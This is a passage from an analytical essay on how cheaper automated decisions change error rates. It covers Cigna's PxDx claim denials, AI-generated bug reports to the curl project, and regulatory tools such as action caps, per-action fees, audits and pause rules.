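Cigna disputes much of this account. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and merely matches codes, without using AI. According to Cigna, a doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it and be paid, and most patients pay nothing extra because in-network doctors shouldn't bill them for a refused claim. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, not to its own profits. But Muney told ProPublica that the system had certainly helped the company's finances.

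The 94% approval rate means the system wasn't built only to refuse claims, but it doesn't show whether the refusals were justified. A system can approve most claims correctly and still refuse the rest on weak evidence. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims reviewed, PxDx reviewed about five million claims in those two months.

One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, who had bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

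### When a wrong denial saves money

The formula for the threshold assumed that a wrong action brings the deployer nothing. A wrong denial is different, because whoever funds the insurance keeps the money unless someone challenges it. Suppose that a denial saves V, that a fraction a of wrongly refused patients appeal and win, and that each appeal costs r to handle. A wrong denial is then worth, on average,

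(1 − a)V − ar − c.

If this is positive, the deployer profits from denying even a claim that is certainly valid, so its best threshold is zero. In the earlier notation, s is negative because the deployer shares in the gains from the error rather than the harm.

For the nerve test, V is about $135. When a denial needed a $300 review, even one that was certain to be right would have lost Cigna $165. With PxDx, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a denial. Even if every appeal succeeds and costs $300 to handle, a wrong denial still brings in about $113 on average. The lower cost therefore made every denial of the test profitable, when none had been before.

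Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in creating PxDx, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective, an insurer might as well "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal".

Cigna didn't go that far, since it paid most of the claims that PxDx reviewed. The calculation leaves out regulators, lawsuits, and employers who might leave Cigna if their staff complained. Cigna's own gain per denial is also smaller than $135 if the savings go to employers, as it says. But only these factors restrain such a deployer, because the cost of issuing a denial no longer does.

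### Appeals, lawsuits and state rules

Appeals are the main source of data on wrong denials, but very few people appeal. In 2024, people with plans from the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA) appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims, or 0.3%. Insurers reversed about a third of those. (These are figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, as quoted by the website Likelier.)

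Appeals are more common when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for privately managed plans in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 43% for the federal marketplace.

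People are more likely to appeal a Medicare Advantage denial when they have a strong case, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor sends in a missing document, so the 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to all denials. If 11.5% of denials were appealed and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, they reversed about 9% of all denials. That sets a minimum for the share of wrong denials, and the true share could be anywhere from slightly higher to several times as high. ProPublica reported that Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate similar to the 80.7% in another part of Cigna's business when she questioned the company about PxDx, but nobody has published the rate for PxDx itself.

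There is also little sign of a general surge in denials. Marketplace insurers refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. That equals the highest rate since 2015, but the lowest rate in that period was 14%. Cigna and some of its rivals were already denying claims in bulk before 2015, so the data include no period before automation. However, the insurance broker NFP notes that a US Senate committee found AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

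Courts have been slow to make Cigna pay for PxDx denials. Patients sued the company in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue but found that the patients hadn't alleged enough to support their claims for unpaid benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he allowed them to try again. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three patients from the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't handled their claims. It is hard for people to sue over an automated decision when the letter they receive may not identify the system that made it.

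By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their arguments about whether the case can cover all affected patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027, well over a decade after Cigna introduced the system.

State lawmakers have focused on keeping a person in charge. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting software alone refuse care on medical grounds, and NFP reports that several other states are considering rules on AI in coverage decisions. A rule that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, where a doctor signed every denial. To restore the old safeguard, a rule would have to require the doctor to read the patient's file, and regulators would have to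 check that this happened. Records of the time spent on each review would help them do this, since 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

### AI-written reports to curl

Software companies and volunteer projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each real flaw they report. Here the deployer is whoever sends the report, and a wrong action is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

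The best records come from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has for years published figures on the flaw reports it receives. From 2019, curl paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each. Finding one used to take skill and many hours. By 2025, anyone could ask a language model to find a flaw and forward the answer. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said that this took the senders no effort but gave his team a couple of hours of work each time.

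Suppose a report takes a day of honest research, which the researcher values at $300. If each genuine flaw earns $1,100, reporting pays when at least 27% of the reports are right. If a report instead takes five minutes and costs $3, reporting pays when at least 0.3% are right. A sender who hopes for the top reward of $10,000 can be even less selective, which Stenberg thinks is why so many reports described their findings as critical.

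The share of genuine reports fell, as the formula predicts, from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN, a Linux news site that covered a talk by Stenberg. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he wrote that about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine by early July and that about 20% were obvious AI output. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The team therefore spent 9 to 72 hours per real flaw when one report in six was genuine, and 30 to 240 hours when one in 20 was.

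Easier reporting may not have been the only cause, since Stenberg also saw more bad reports that he couldn't trace to AI. Some senders sincerely believed they were helping. A person who trusts a model's confident but false claim has a poor estimate of p, and might send the same report even if their threshold were much higher.

The curl project tried to put more of the burden on senders, without much success. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but anyone can open a new account. When the project asked people to declare their use of AI, they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

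### Better reports in 2026

What happened next is the clearest civilian case of actions becoming more accurate while still requiring little effort. Reports became less frequent for a few weeks, although Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that some AI junk was still arriving. From March, reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but between 15% and 16% were now genuine, a share as high as before AI or slightly higher. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report showed signs of AI use and that junk was no longer a problem.

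Ending the reward probably removed some of the worst senders, because without it people have no reason to send even a report that takes no effort, unless they want credit or want to help. But that can't explain why the total number of reports doubled. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time, so better models probably explain much of the improvement.

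The reward may still matter. Google paused its own open-source bounty because the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid, according to an ITPro headline. If better models had eliminated junk reports everywhere, Google would have had less reason to pause the bounty.

Better models also made it easier for senders to check their findings. The most convincing evidence of a flaw is a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers it. Writing one used to take an expert, and Stenberg explains that a sender who leaves it out passes this work to the project. An AI agent can now write the program, run it and discard the finding if nothing happens. In May, someone scanned curl with Anthropic's model Mythos, and the analysis rechecked each finding against the source code before recording it. It listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, and Stenberg presumed that the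 scan had used "a rather high threshold for certainty". It was less reliable about security, as the team accepted only one of the five flaws it listed as confirmed vulnerabilities.

Wrong reports to curl increased even as the share of genuine ones rose. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May 2026, about twice the 2025 rate. That suggests about 3.5 reports a week in 2025 and 7 in 2026. About 5% were genuine in 2025 and 15.5% in 2026, so genuine reports rose from about one every six weeks to one a week, while the others rose from 3.3 to 5.9 a week. In the worked example, a better classifier likewise led to more wrong actions as well as more right ones.

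In 2026, about 43% of reports described a real bug that wasn't a security flaw. If those count as right, only about three reports a week were useless, which is probably no more than in 2025, when there were half as many reports in total.

The genuine reports were also a burden. Someone has to confirm each flaw, fix it, work out when it entered the code and write a public warning. According to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026, the project received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. His wife worried about his working hours, and the team later stopped accepting reports for all of July. The senders did none of this work, so they had no reason to slow down.

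### Smaller flaws and a stricter recipient

Senders also began to report less serious flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source software, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that five were genuine, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

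Although 91% of the reports described a real problem, only 11% described what they claimed to. Many involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try. A human researcher would probably not have spent a week on such a flaw, but a model can look for thousands of them. The same change happened at Cigna, where lower costs made it worthwhile to pursue claims worth about a hundred dollars.

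Every security warning about curl, even for a minor flaw, sends teams around the world to update their copies. Stenberg estimates that about thirty billion copies exist. The project has therefore raised its threshold and now treats more of the least likely flaws as ordinary bugs. It can't ignore every minor flaw, because people who report them can appeal to the organisation that oversees the public list of vulnerabilities. One appeal, about a web address that begins with a dot, lasted from February to June 2026, and the organisation asked curl for its reasons three times before it agreed with the project.

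However, a sender using a stricter threshold could have missed an important flaw. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and released the next version two weeks early.

### Why cheaper checks helped curl

In all four cases, people other than the sender bore most of the harm from wrong actions. The cases differ in what the sender gained from an error and what a check would have required.

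| Case | What a wrong action brings the sender | Who bears most of the harm | What a check requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takedown notices | Almost nothing | Owners of removed pages | A person opening the link |
| Robodebt | The debt, unless the person contests it | Benefit recipients | Pay records for each fortnight |
| PxDx denials | The price of the test, unless someone appeals | Patients or their doctors | A doctor reading the file |
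| curl reports, 2025 | A small chance of a reward | The maintainers | An expert testing the code |
| curl reports, 2026 | Almost nothing | The maintainers | A model testing the code |

Checking is worthwhile when it costs less than (1 − p)(c + sH), the most it can save the deployer. Someone who reports a flaw to curl gains nothing from being wrong, so even a small interest in being right justifies a check that costs a few cents. For the nerve test, sH is about −$113 and c is a few cents, so the expression is negative. A plan that cared only about money wouldn't check its denials even if checks were free, because each error it found would cost it about $113.

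Cheaper AI could therefore have very different effects in these two settings. A model can probably read a patient's file for less than a dollar. An insurer could use it to identify patients like van Terheyden before refusing their claims, or to find more claims to refuse. Which use is more profitable depends mostly on how often patients appeal, what courts award and what regulators require, and much less on the price of the model. The same was true of Robodebt, where the evidence that would have cleared people was often in their employers' payroll records.

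The sender's identity matters too. In August 2025, when curl was receiving its worst reports, Google's Big Sleep team used an AI agent to find a real flaw (Stenberg, 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*). Google probably had better tools than most senders, but it also reported under its own name and couldn't escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Anthropic is in a similar position with its scanner. After the 45 reports in November, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

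## Caps and charges on actions

When Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, nothing forced Anthropic to choose among them. If curl accepted only ten reports a month from each sender, Anthropic would have a reason to send the ten it trusted most. A limit like this is an *action budget*, a cap on the number of actions a deployer may take, or the expected harm it may cause, in a given period. The cap on police searches that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson proposed is another example. A regulator can instead charge a fee for each action without limiting the number.

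### How a cap makes a deployer choosy

In the worked example, a deployer that pays 0.1 per action and bears none of the harm has a threshold of 1% and takes 99 right actions and 596 wrong ones. Suppose a regulator allows it only 100 actions per 1,000 candidates. The deployer earns most by acting on the 100 highest-scoring candidates, so it takes about 56 right actions and 44 wrong ones. The weakest case it acts on has p = 0.30, so the cap raises the threshold from 1% to 30%.

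The *shadow price* of a cap is what one more action would be worth to the deployer. The next candidate has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and costs 0.1 to act on, so the shadow price is 0.30 × 10 − 0.1, or about 2.9. A fee of 2.9 per action would raise the cost of each action to 3.0 and the threshold to 3.0/10 = 0.30, so the deployer would choose the same 100 candidates as under the cap. Deployers would still prefer the cap, because the fee would take 290 of the 551 that this deployer earns with the cap alone.

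If each wrong action does 5 units of harm to someone else, either rule raises total welfare from −2,060 to about 331, provided that somebody can use the fee money. Making the deployer fully liable would raise it to 335. But the regulator has to set the cap or fee at a good level. A cap of 400 would allow 308 wrong actions and leave total welfare at about −660.

A cap makes a deployer selective only if the deployer ranks its candidates. An agent that handles candidates in order of arrival and keeps its old threshold of 1% will use up its 100 actions on the first 100 that pass. About 14 of those will be right and 86 wrong. To do better, the agent has to estimate in advance which threshold will make its 100 actions last.

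### Prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control an activity: fixing its amount and setting a price on it. He showed that the two are equivalent if the regulator knows everything, so any advantage of one over the other must come from uncertainty. The table applies this to the worked example, in which the regulator sets a cap of 100 or a fee of 2.9 and then something changes.

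| What changes | Right, with cap | Wrong, with cap | Right, with fee | Wrong, with fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| Warranted cases become ten times rarer | 7 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
| Warranted cases become three times as common | 93 | 7 | 245 | 128 |
| The deployer examines twice as many candidates | 72 | 28 | 113 | 89 |
| A right action is worth ten times as much | 56 | 44 | 95 | 379 |

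When warranted cases become rarer, a deployer under the cap still uses its whole allowance. Its hundredth-best candidate has only a 2% chance of warranting action, but a 2% chance of gaining 10 is worth 0.2, and acting costs 0.1. With the fee, the deployer almost stops acting. When warranted cases become more common, the cap makes the deployer ignore 207 of the 300 warranted cases, while the fee lets it act more often.

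The cap limits wrong actions better than the fee does when the deployer examines more candidates or has more to gain. A deployer that values a right action at 100 will pay the fee and act on anyone with a 3% chance of warranting action. This may be desirable if everyone else also values right actions more highly, as when a disease becomes deadlier. If only the deployer values them more highly, the fee has become too low.

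Weitzman derived a formula for the difference. Suppose the regulator sets the fee equal to the harm that one more action would do at the planned number of actions, and then the deployer's gain from each action turns out to be higher than expected by an amount a. Under a cap, nothing changes. Under a fee, the deployer takes more actions until its gain from another one is no more than the fee. If that gain falls by g with each action, it takes a/g extra actions, which are worth a²/(2g) more to it than the fees it pays on them. But if the harm of one more action rises by h each time, the extra actions also do ha²/(2g²) more harm than the fees reflect. On average, the fee does better than the cap by

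σ²(g − h) / (2g²),

where σ² is the average value of a². If σ is 1 and g is 0.02, the fee is better by 25 when the harm per action is constant (h = 0), but the cap is better by 50 when h is 0.06.

A fee is better when errors harm each victim separately. A shop that wrongly refuses a customer does that customer about the same harm whether it refuses ten others or 10,000. A cap is better when errors pile up on people with limited time, such as curl's maintainers, because one more report does far more harm in a busy week than in a quiet one. Weitzman gives a similar example of a river just clean enough to swim in, where a little more pollution makes a big difference. He also thought planners who are unsure of both the cost and benefit curves would often prefer to fix quantities, because a badly chosen price can lead to much larger mistakes.

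The formula assumes that the regulator's error about the deployer's gain is unrelated to the harm. In the example with rarer warranted cases, the two are connected, because a fall in the base rate makes the hundredth action both less valuable to the deployer and more likely to hurt someone. Weitzman notes that a connection in this direction favours prices, which explains why the fee does so well in that example.

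Fees have another advantage over caps when there are many deployers. A cap of 100 actions per deployer allows a careless company as many actions as a careful one, whereas a uniform fee lets deployers with strong cases act more often than those with weak ones.

### Israel's daily limit

The best-documented action budget in war was a daily limit that the Israeli military kept for two days in October 2023. On 8 October, the high command ordered that all strikes in Gaza together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. The day before, the military had raised its limit for a single strike to 20 civilians. Officials told Kingsley that the daily limit was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. If every strike had put 20 civilians at risk, the military would have reached the daily limit after 25 strikes.

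A daily limit gives commanders a reason to be selective that a limit per strike doesn't. An officer who waited until a fighter was away from his family left more of the daily allowance for other strikes, whereas under the 20-civilian rule alone, waiting freed up nothing. Commanders who ran short would have had a reason to pass up low-ranking fighters at home with their relatives and save the allowance for more important targets. But the limit wouldn't have made officers any surer of whom they were attacking, since a strike on a doubtful target who was alone at home used none of the allowance.

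Michael Schmitt, the West Point scholar who co-wrote the article on precision warfare, warned that mid-ranking officers might interpret the limit as a quota. Suppose that in the worked example only one candidate in 1,000 warrants action. A deployer that treats 100 actions as a maximum takes about 15, because each of the others is worth less than 0.1. A deployer that treats 100 as a target takes all 100, and at least 99 of those actions are wrong. Officers were already under pressure to propose targets, which made the danger real, but there is no evidence that anyone read the limit this way.

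The high command then removed the limit, and officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. Gaza's authorities later reported more than 500 deaths on some days, but it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether they all died on the day they were reported. Two days is too short to tell whether the limit saved lives.

A deployer that sets its own cap has the most reason to remove it when the cap matters most. If the value of a right action rises from 10 to 100, the shadow price of the 100-action cap rises from 2.9 to about 30. Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake, so they would have seen each strike the limit prevented as a great loss. A cap is more likely to last if someone other than the deployer controls it.

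A budget for expected harm also depends on good estimates of that harm. The military's phone-based model usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as the rest of its neighbourhood. But power cuts take phones off the network, and people often crowd together in wartime. If the model missed half of the civilians, a limit of 500 would really have allowed 1,000. The military rarely tried to count the dead after a strike, so it had little chance to correct the model.

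### Limits on grant applications

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. An investigator with 40 drafts therefore has to pick the best six. NIH (2025) introduced the limit after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

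However, the limit affects very few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If everyone who used to submit one application now submitted two, their total would double without anyone reaching the limit.

NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 meeting of its advisory councils. NIH already had more than 35,000 for January 2027 before the deadlines for small-business grants had passed. AI may be only part of the reason. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of awards fell in both 2025 and 2026, which probably left more researchers looking for money.

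The increase extends beyond the United States. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports on a study of 12 funders around the world, which received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote about the study in *Nature*, say it isn't yet possible to determine how much of the increase AI caused. Only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018, so a cap would also hold back many good applications.

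NIH review panels usually discuss about half of the applications, but because of the volume, most will discuss only 30 to 35% for January 2027. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without a discussion. To protect reviewers' time, NIH would need to cap the total number of applications and then decide who could apply.

Caps on individuals also encourage people to split their actions between several names. UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers who are close to the limit to think carefully about whom they list as lead investigator. The university says this is to avoid overcommitting one person, but a laboratory with two senior scientists could submit twelve applications the same way. It would soon run out of names, because the limit also covers joint leads and it is difficult to invent a scientist with a job and a publication record. A bug hunter can open a new account in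 minutes, so a cap per account would do little to limit bad reports.

NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written. Rees and Wilsdon call this rule "impossible to enforce". The cap is much easier to enforce because NIH only has to count applications under each name.

### Charging for email

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed a charge on email in the form of a puzzle that the sender's computer must solve for every message. In the simplest version, the computer turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x, then finds another number whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by a large prime. With a prime of the size they suggest, this takes about a thousand multiplications, but the recipient's computer can check the answer with one. The sender can't reuse an answer because x depends on the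 recipient and the time.

In one example, senders must solve a puzzle for each email, and each puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would need 200 seconds of computing time, while a spammer could send at most 8,640 emails a day from each computer. Friends could exempt one another, and an authority could sell approved bulk senders a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

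This kind of fee wastes resources. In the worked example, if deployers spent the 290 on pointless computing instead of paying it as a charge, total welfare would fall from about 331 to about 41. The fee also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, unless someone keeps making the puzzles harder.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They assumed that a spammer needed to earn about $2 a day from each computer and could charge advertisers up to 0.1 cents per email. The spammer would then break even at 2,000 emails a day per computer, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

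But many spammers were using hijacked computers. If they had a million of them, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that took 346 seconds. Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the email habits of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the puzzles would have prevented 5% to 13% of legitimate users from sending email as quickly as they did. Dwork agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable, according to an article on CircleID, a website about the internet industry.

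Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed making senders solve a puzzle for each message, with the difficulty based on their record. New senders, and anyone caught sending spam, would get puzzles that took 350 seconds. After 14 messages without detected spam, the time would fall to ten seconds. In their simulation, where a filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds on each message and legitimate users spent 52.

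A filter that good could delete the spam itself, so the puzzles would add little. They would be more useful with a poor filter. If it caught only 30% of spam, a spammer would still almost never get 14 messages in a row past it, and would have to do the longer computation more than 99% of the time. Requiring more computing from newcomers also prevents spammers from escaping a bad record by changing addresses, but an honest newcomer would need about 80 minutes of computing to send the first 14 messages.

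### Fees on trading orders

Trading firms use software that places, changes and withdraws huge numbers of orders to buy or sell shares. Most of these orders never lead to a trade. An extra order costs the firm almost nothing, but the exchange has to process it. In 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began to charge firms that made more than 70 orders for each trade in a month. A firm could avoid the fee if at least 1.4% of its orders led to trades.

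Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that firms with high order-to-trade ratios reduced them. Some had previously placed more than 1,000 orders per trade in a single company's shares. The fee had little effect on how easily or cheaply others could trade. Jørgensen and colleagues think this was because the exchange didn't count orders that stayed open for more than a second or improved on the best available price. Such orders help other traders even if nobody accepts them.

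Italy set its limit at 100 orders per trade and made no such exceptions. Friederich and Payne found that the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices then collapsed (*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, 2014). After Canada introduced a fee on orders, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%, according to a study that Jørgensen and colleagues cite. A fee on every action can therefore discourage useful actions that look wasteful.

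In India, by contrast, the ratio of orders to trades fell and trading became easier when the exchange charged a fee on all orders for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a share's price. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, covers both this fee and a later one from the regulator that exempted orders within 1% of the last price. After the regulator's fee, firms moved their orders inside that range, and the overall ratio didn't change.

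The exemptions may have worked better in Oslo because a firm qualified by leaving an order open for a second, which gives other traders a chance to accept it, whereas in India a firm only had to change its price slightly. India's broader fee still covered only one market. After the exchange introduced it, firms placed more orders in the market for the shares themselves, where no fee applied.

Firms can also respond to a fee on actions by making each action larger. In an earlier version of the Oslo study, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2016) reported that the average order grew. Larger orders are fairly harmless in a stock market, but larger strikes could be disastrous in a war. Two senior Israeli officials told Kingsley that the air force had used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers when a smaller weapon could have killed the target. Capping the number of strikes would have given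 it even more reason to do so, unlike capping the number of civilians endangered.

### Spending and rate limits on AI agents

A business that uses AI agents can limit how much they spend or how many actions they take per minute. A fixed spending limit allows more actions when prices fall. At the June 2026 price of OpenAI's small Luna model, $100 a day paid for about 4,300 checks of a customer's history. By late September, it paid for about 44,000. A business that left its limit at $100 would have allowed about ten times as much activity without deciding to.

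Spending limits can also lead an agent to cut back on checks instead of refusals. Checking a customer's history uses tokens, while refusing a payment costs almost nothing, so an agent near its limit can save more by skipping checks than by refusing fewer payments. Deployers would do better to cap the actions that affect people, such as refusals, account closures and deletions, and leave the agent free to read and check.

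A limit on actions per minute may not make an agent more selective. At one action a minute, an agent can take 1,440 actions a day. In the worked example, 695 of 1,000 candidates pass the 1% threshold, so an agent that receives 1,000 candidates a day can still act on all 695. But the limit does reduce the number of wrong actions an agent can take during a fault. If a fault starts at midnight and someone notices at 8 a.m., the agent can have taken at most 480 wrong actions. Without the limit, it might have taken hundreds of thousands. To provide this protection, the limit has to cover all of the deployer's agents together, because starting another agent is even easier than opening another account.

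### Rules based on errors

Caps and fees apply equally to right and wrong actions. A regulator can instead restrict only the errors, but then someone has to find out which actions were wrong.

| Rule | What someone has to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Cap on actions, or fee per action | How many actions each deployer takes |
| Cap on expected harm | How much harm each action is likely to do |
| Ceiling on the error rate | Whether each action in a random sample was right |
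| Random audits with fines | Whether each audited action was right |
| Pause after grave harm | Whether grave harm happened and whether the system contributed |

In the worked example, a regulator's ceiling of 44% on the share of a deployer's actions that are wrong has the same effect as the cap of 100. If warranted cases become ten times rarer, the ceiling allows the deployer only one or two actions per 1,000 candidates, so it adapts much as the fee does. But the ceiling doesn't limit the total number of errors, and a deployer can offset doubtful actions with easy ones, because each extra action that is certain to be right allows almost 0.8 more wrong ones.

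The regulator also has to specify the denominator of the error rate. Cigna's software approved 94% of the claims it reviewed, so it would have met a rule that allowed errors in 10% of claims even if every denial had been wrong. A limit on the share of denials that were wrong would have been much stricter.

Measuring an error rate takes many checks. If an auditor examines 100 random actions and finds 44 wrong, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 34% to 54%. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1%, the auditor has to check about 300 actions and find no errors. Appeals can't replace this sample, because the people who appeal aren't typical. Checking a debt like those in the Robodebt scheme would require pay records for every fortnight, and checking an airstrike would require an investigation of who died.

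Random audits need fewer checks if each error the auditors find leads to a large fine. Suppose auditors examine one action in 50 and fine the deployer 250 for each wrong action they find. The expected fine for a wrong action is 5, so the deployer sets the same threshold of 0.34 as it would under full liability for 5 units of harm. Victims don't have to notice the error or sue. If the auditors recognise only half of the errors they examine, the fine has to be 500. Fines work less well against government departments, which may pass the cost on to taxpayers.

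A pause rule forces a deployer to stop using a system after a disaster. Some software teams have an "error budget", and when a service fails more often than the budget allows, they stop releasing new versions until they fix the problem. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, proposes something similar for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation.

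The prospect of a pause can make a deployer more careful before anything goes wrong. If one wrong action in 200 causes grave harm, and a pause means a loss of 1,000 for the deployer, the expected loss from a wrong action is again 5. The rule also restrains deployers that act very often. If one strike in 10,000 causes a disaster, a campaign of 500 strikes has about a 5% chance of causing at least one, and a campaign of 13,500 has a 74% chance. The commentary gives 13,500 as the number of American strikes for Iran. But the rule does nothing about thousands of small errors, such as refused payments. A pause could also do harm if officers had to go back to a slower method that made more mistakes.

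A pause rule depends heavily on who decides whether the evidence is credible. The strike on the girls' school in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, and an initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. By 1 July, the Pentagon still hadn't published a final conclusion. In the meantime, it had made Maven a permanent programme. A rule that required the military's final report would not have triggered a pause in those four months.
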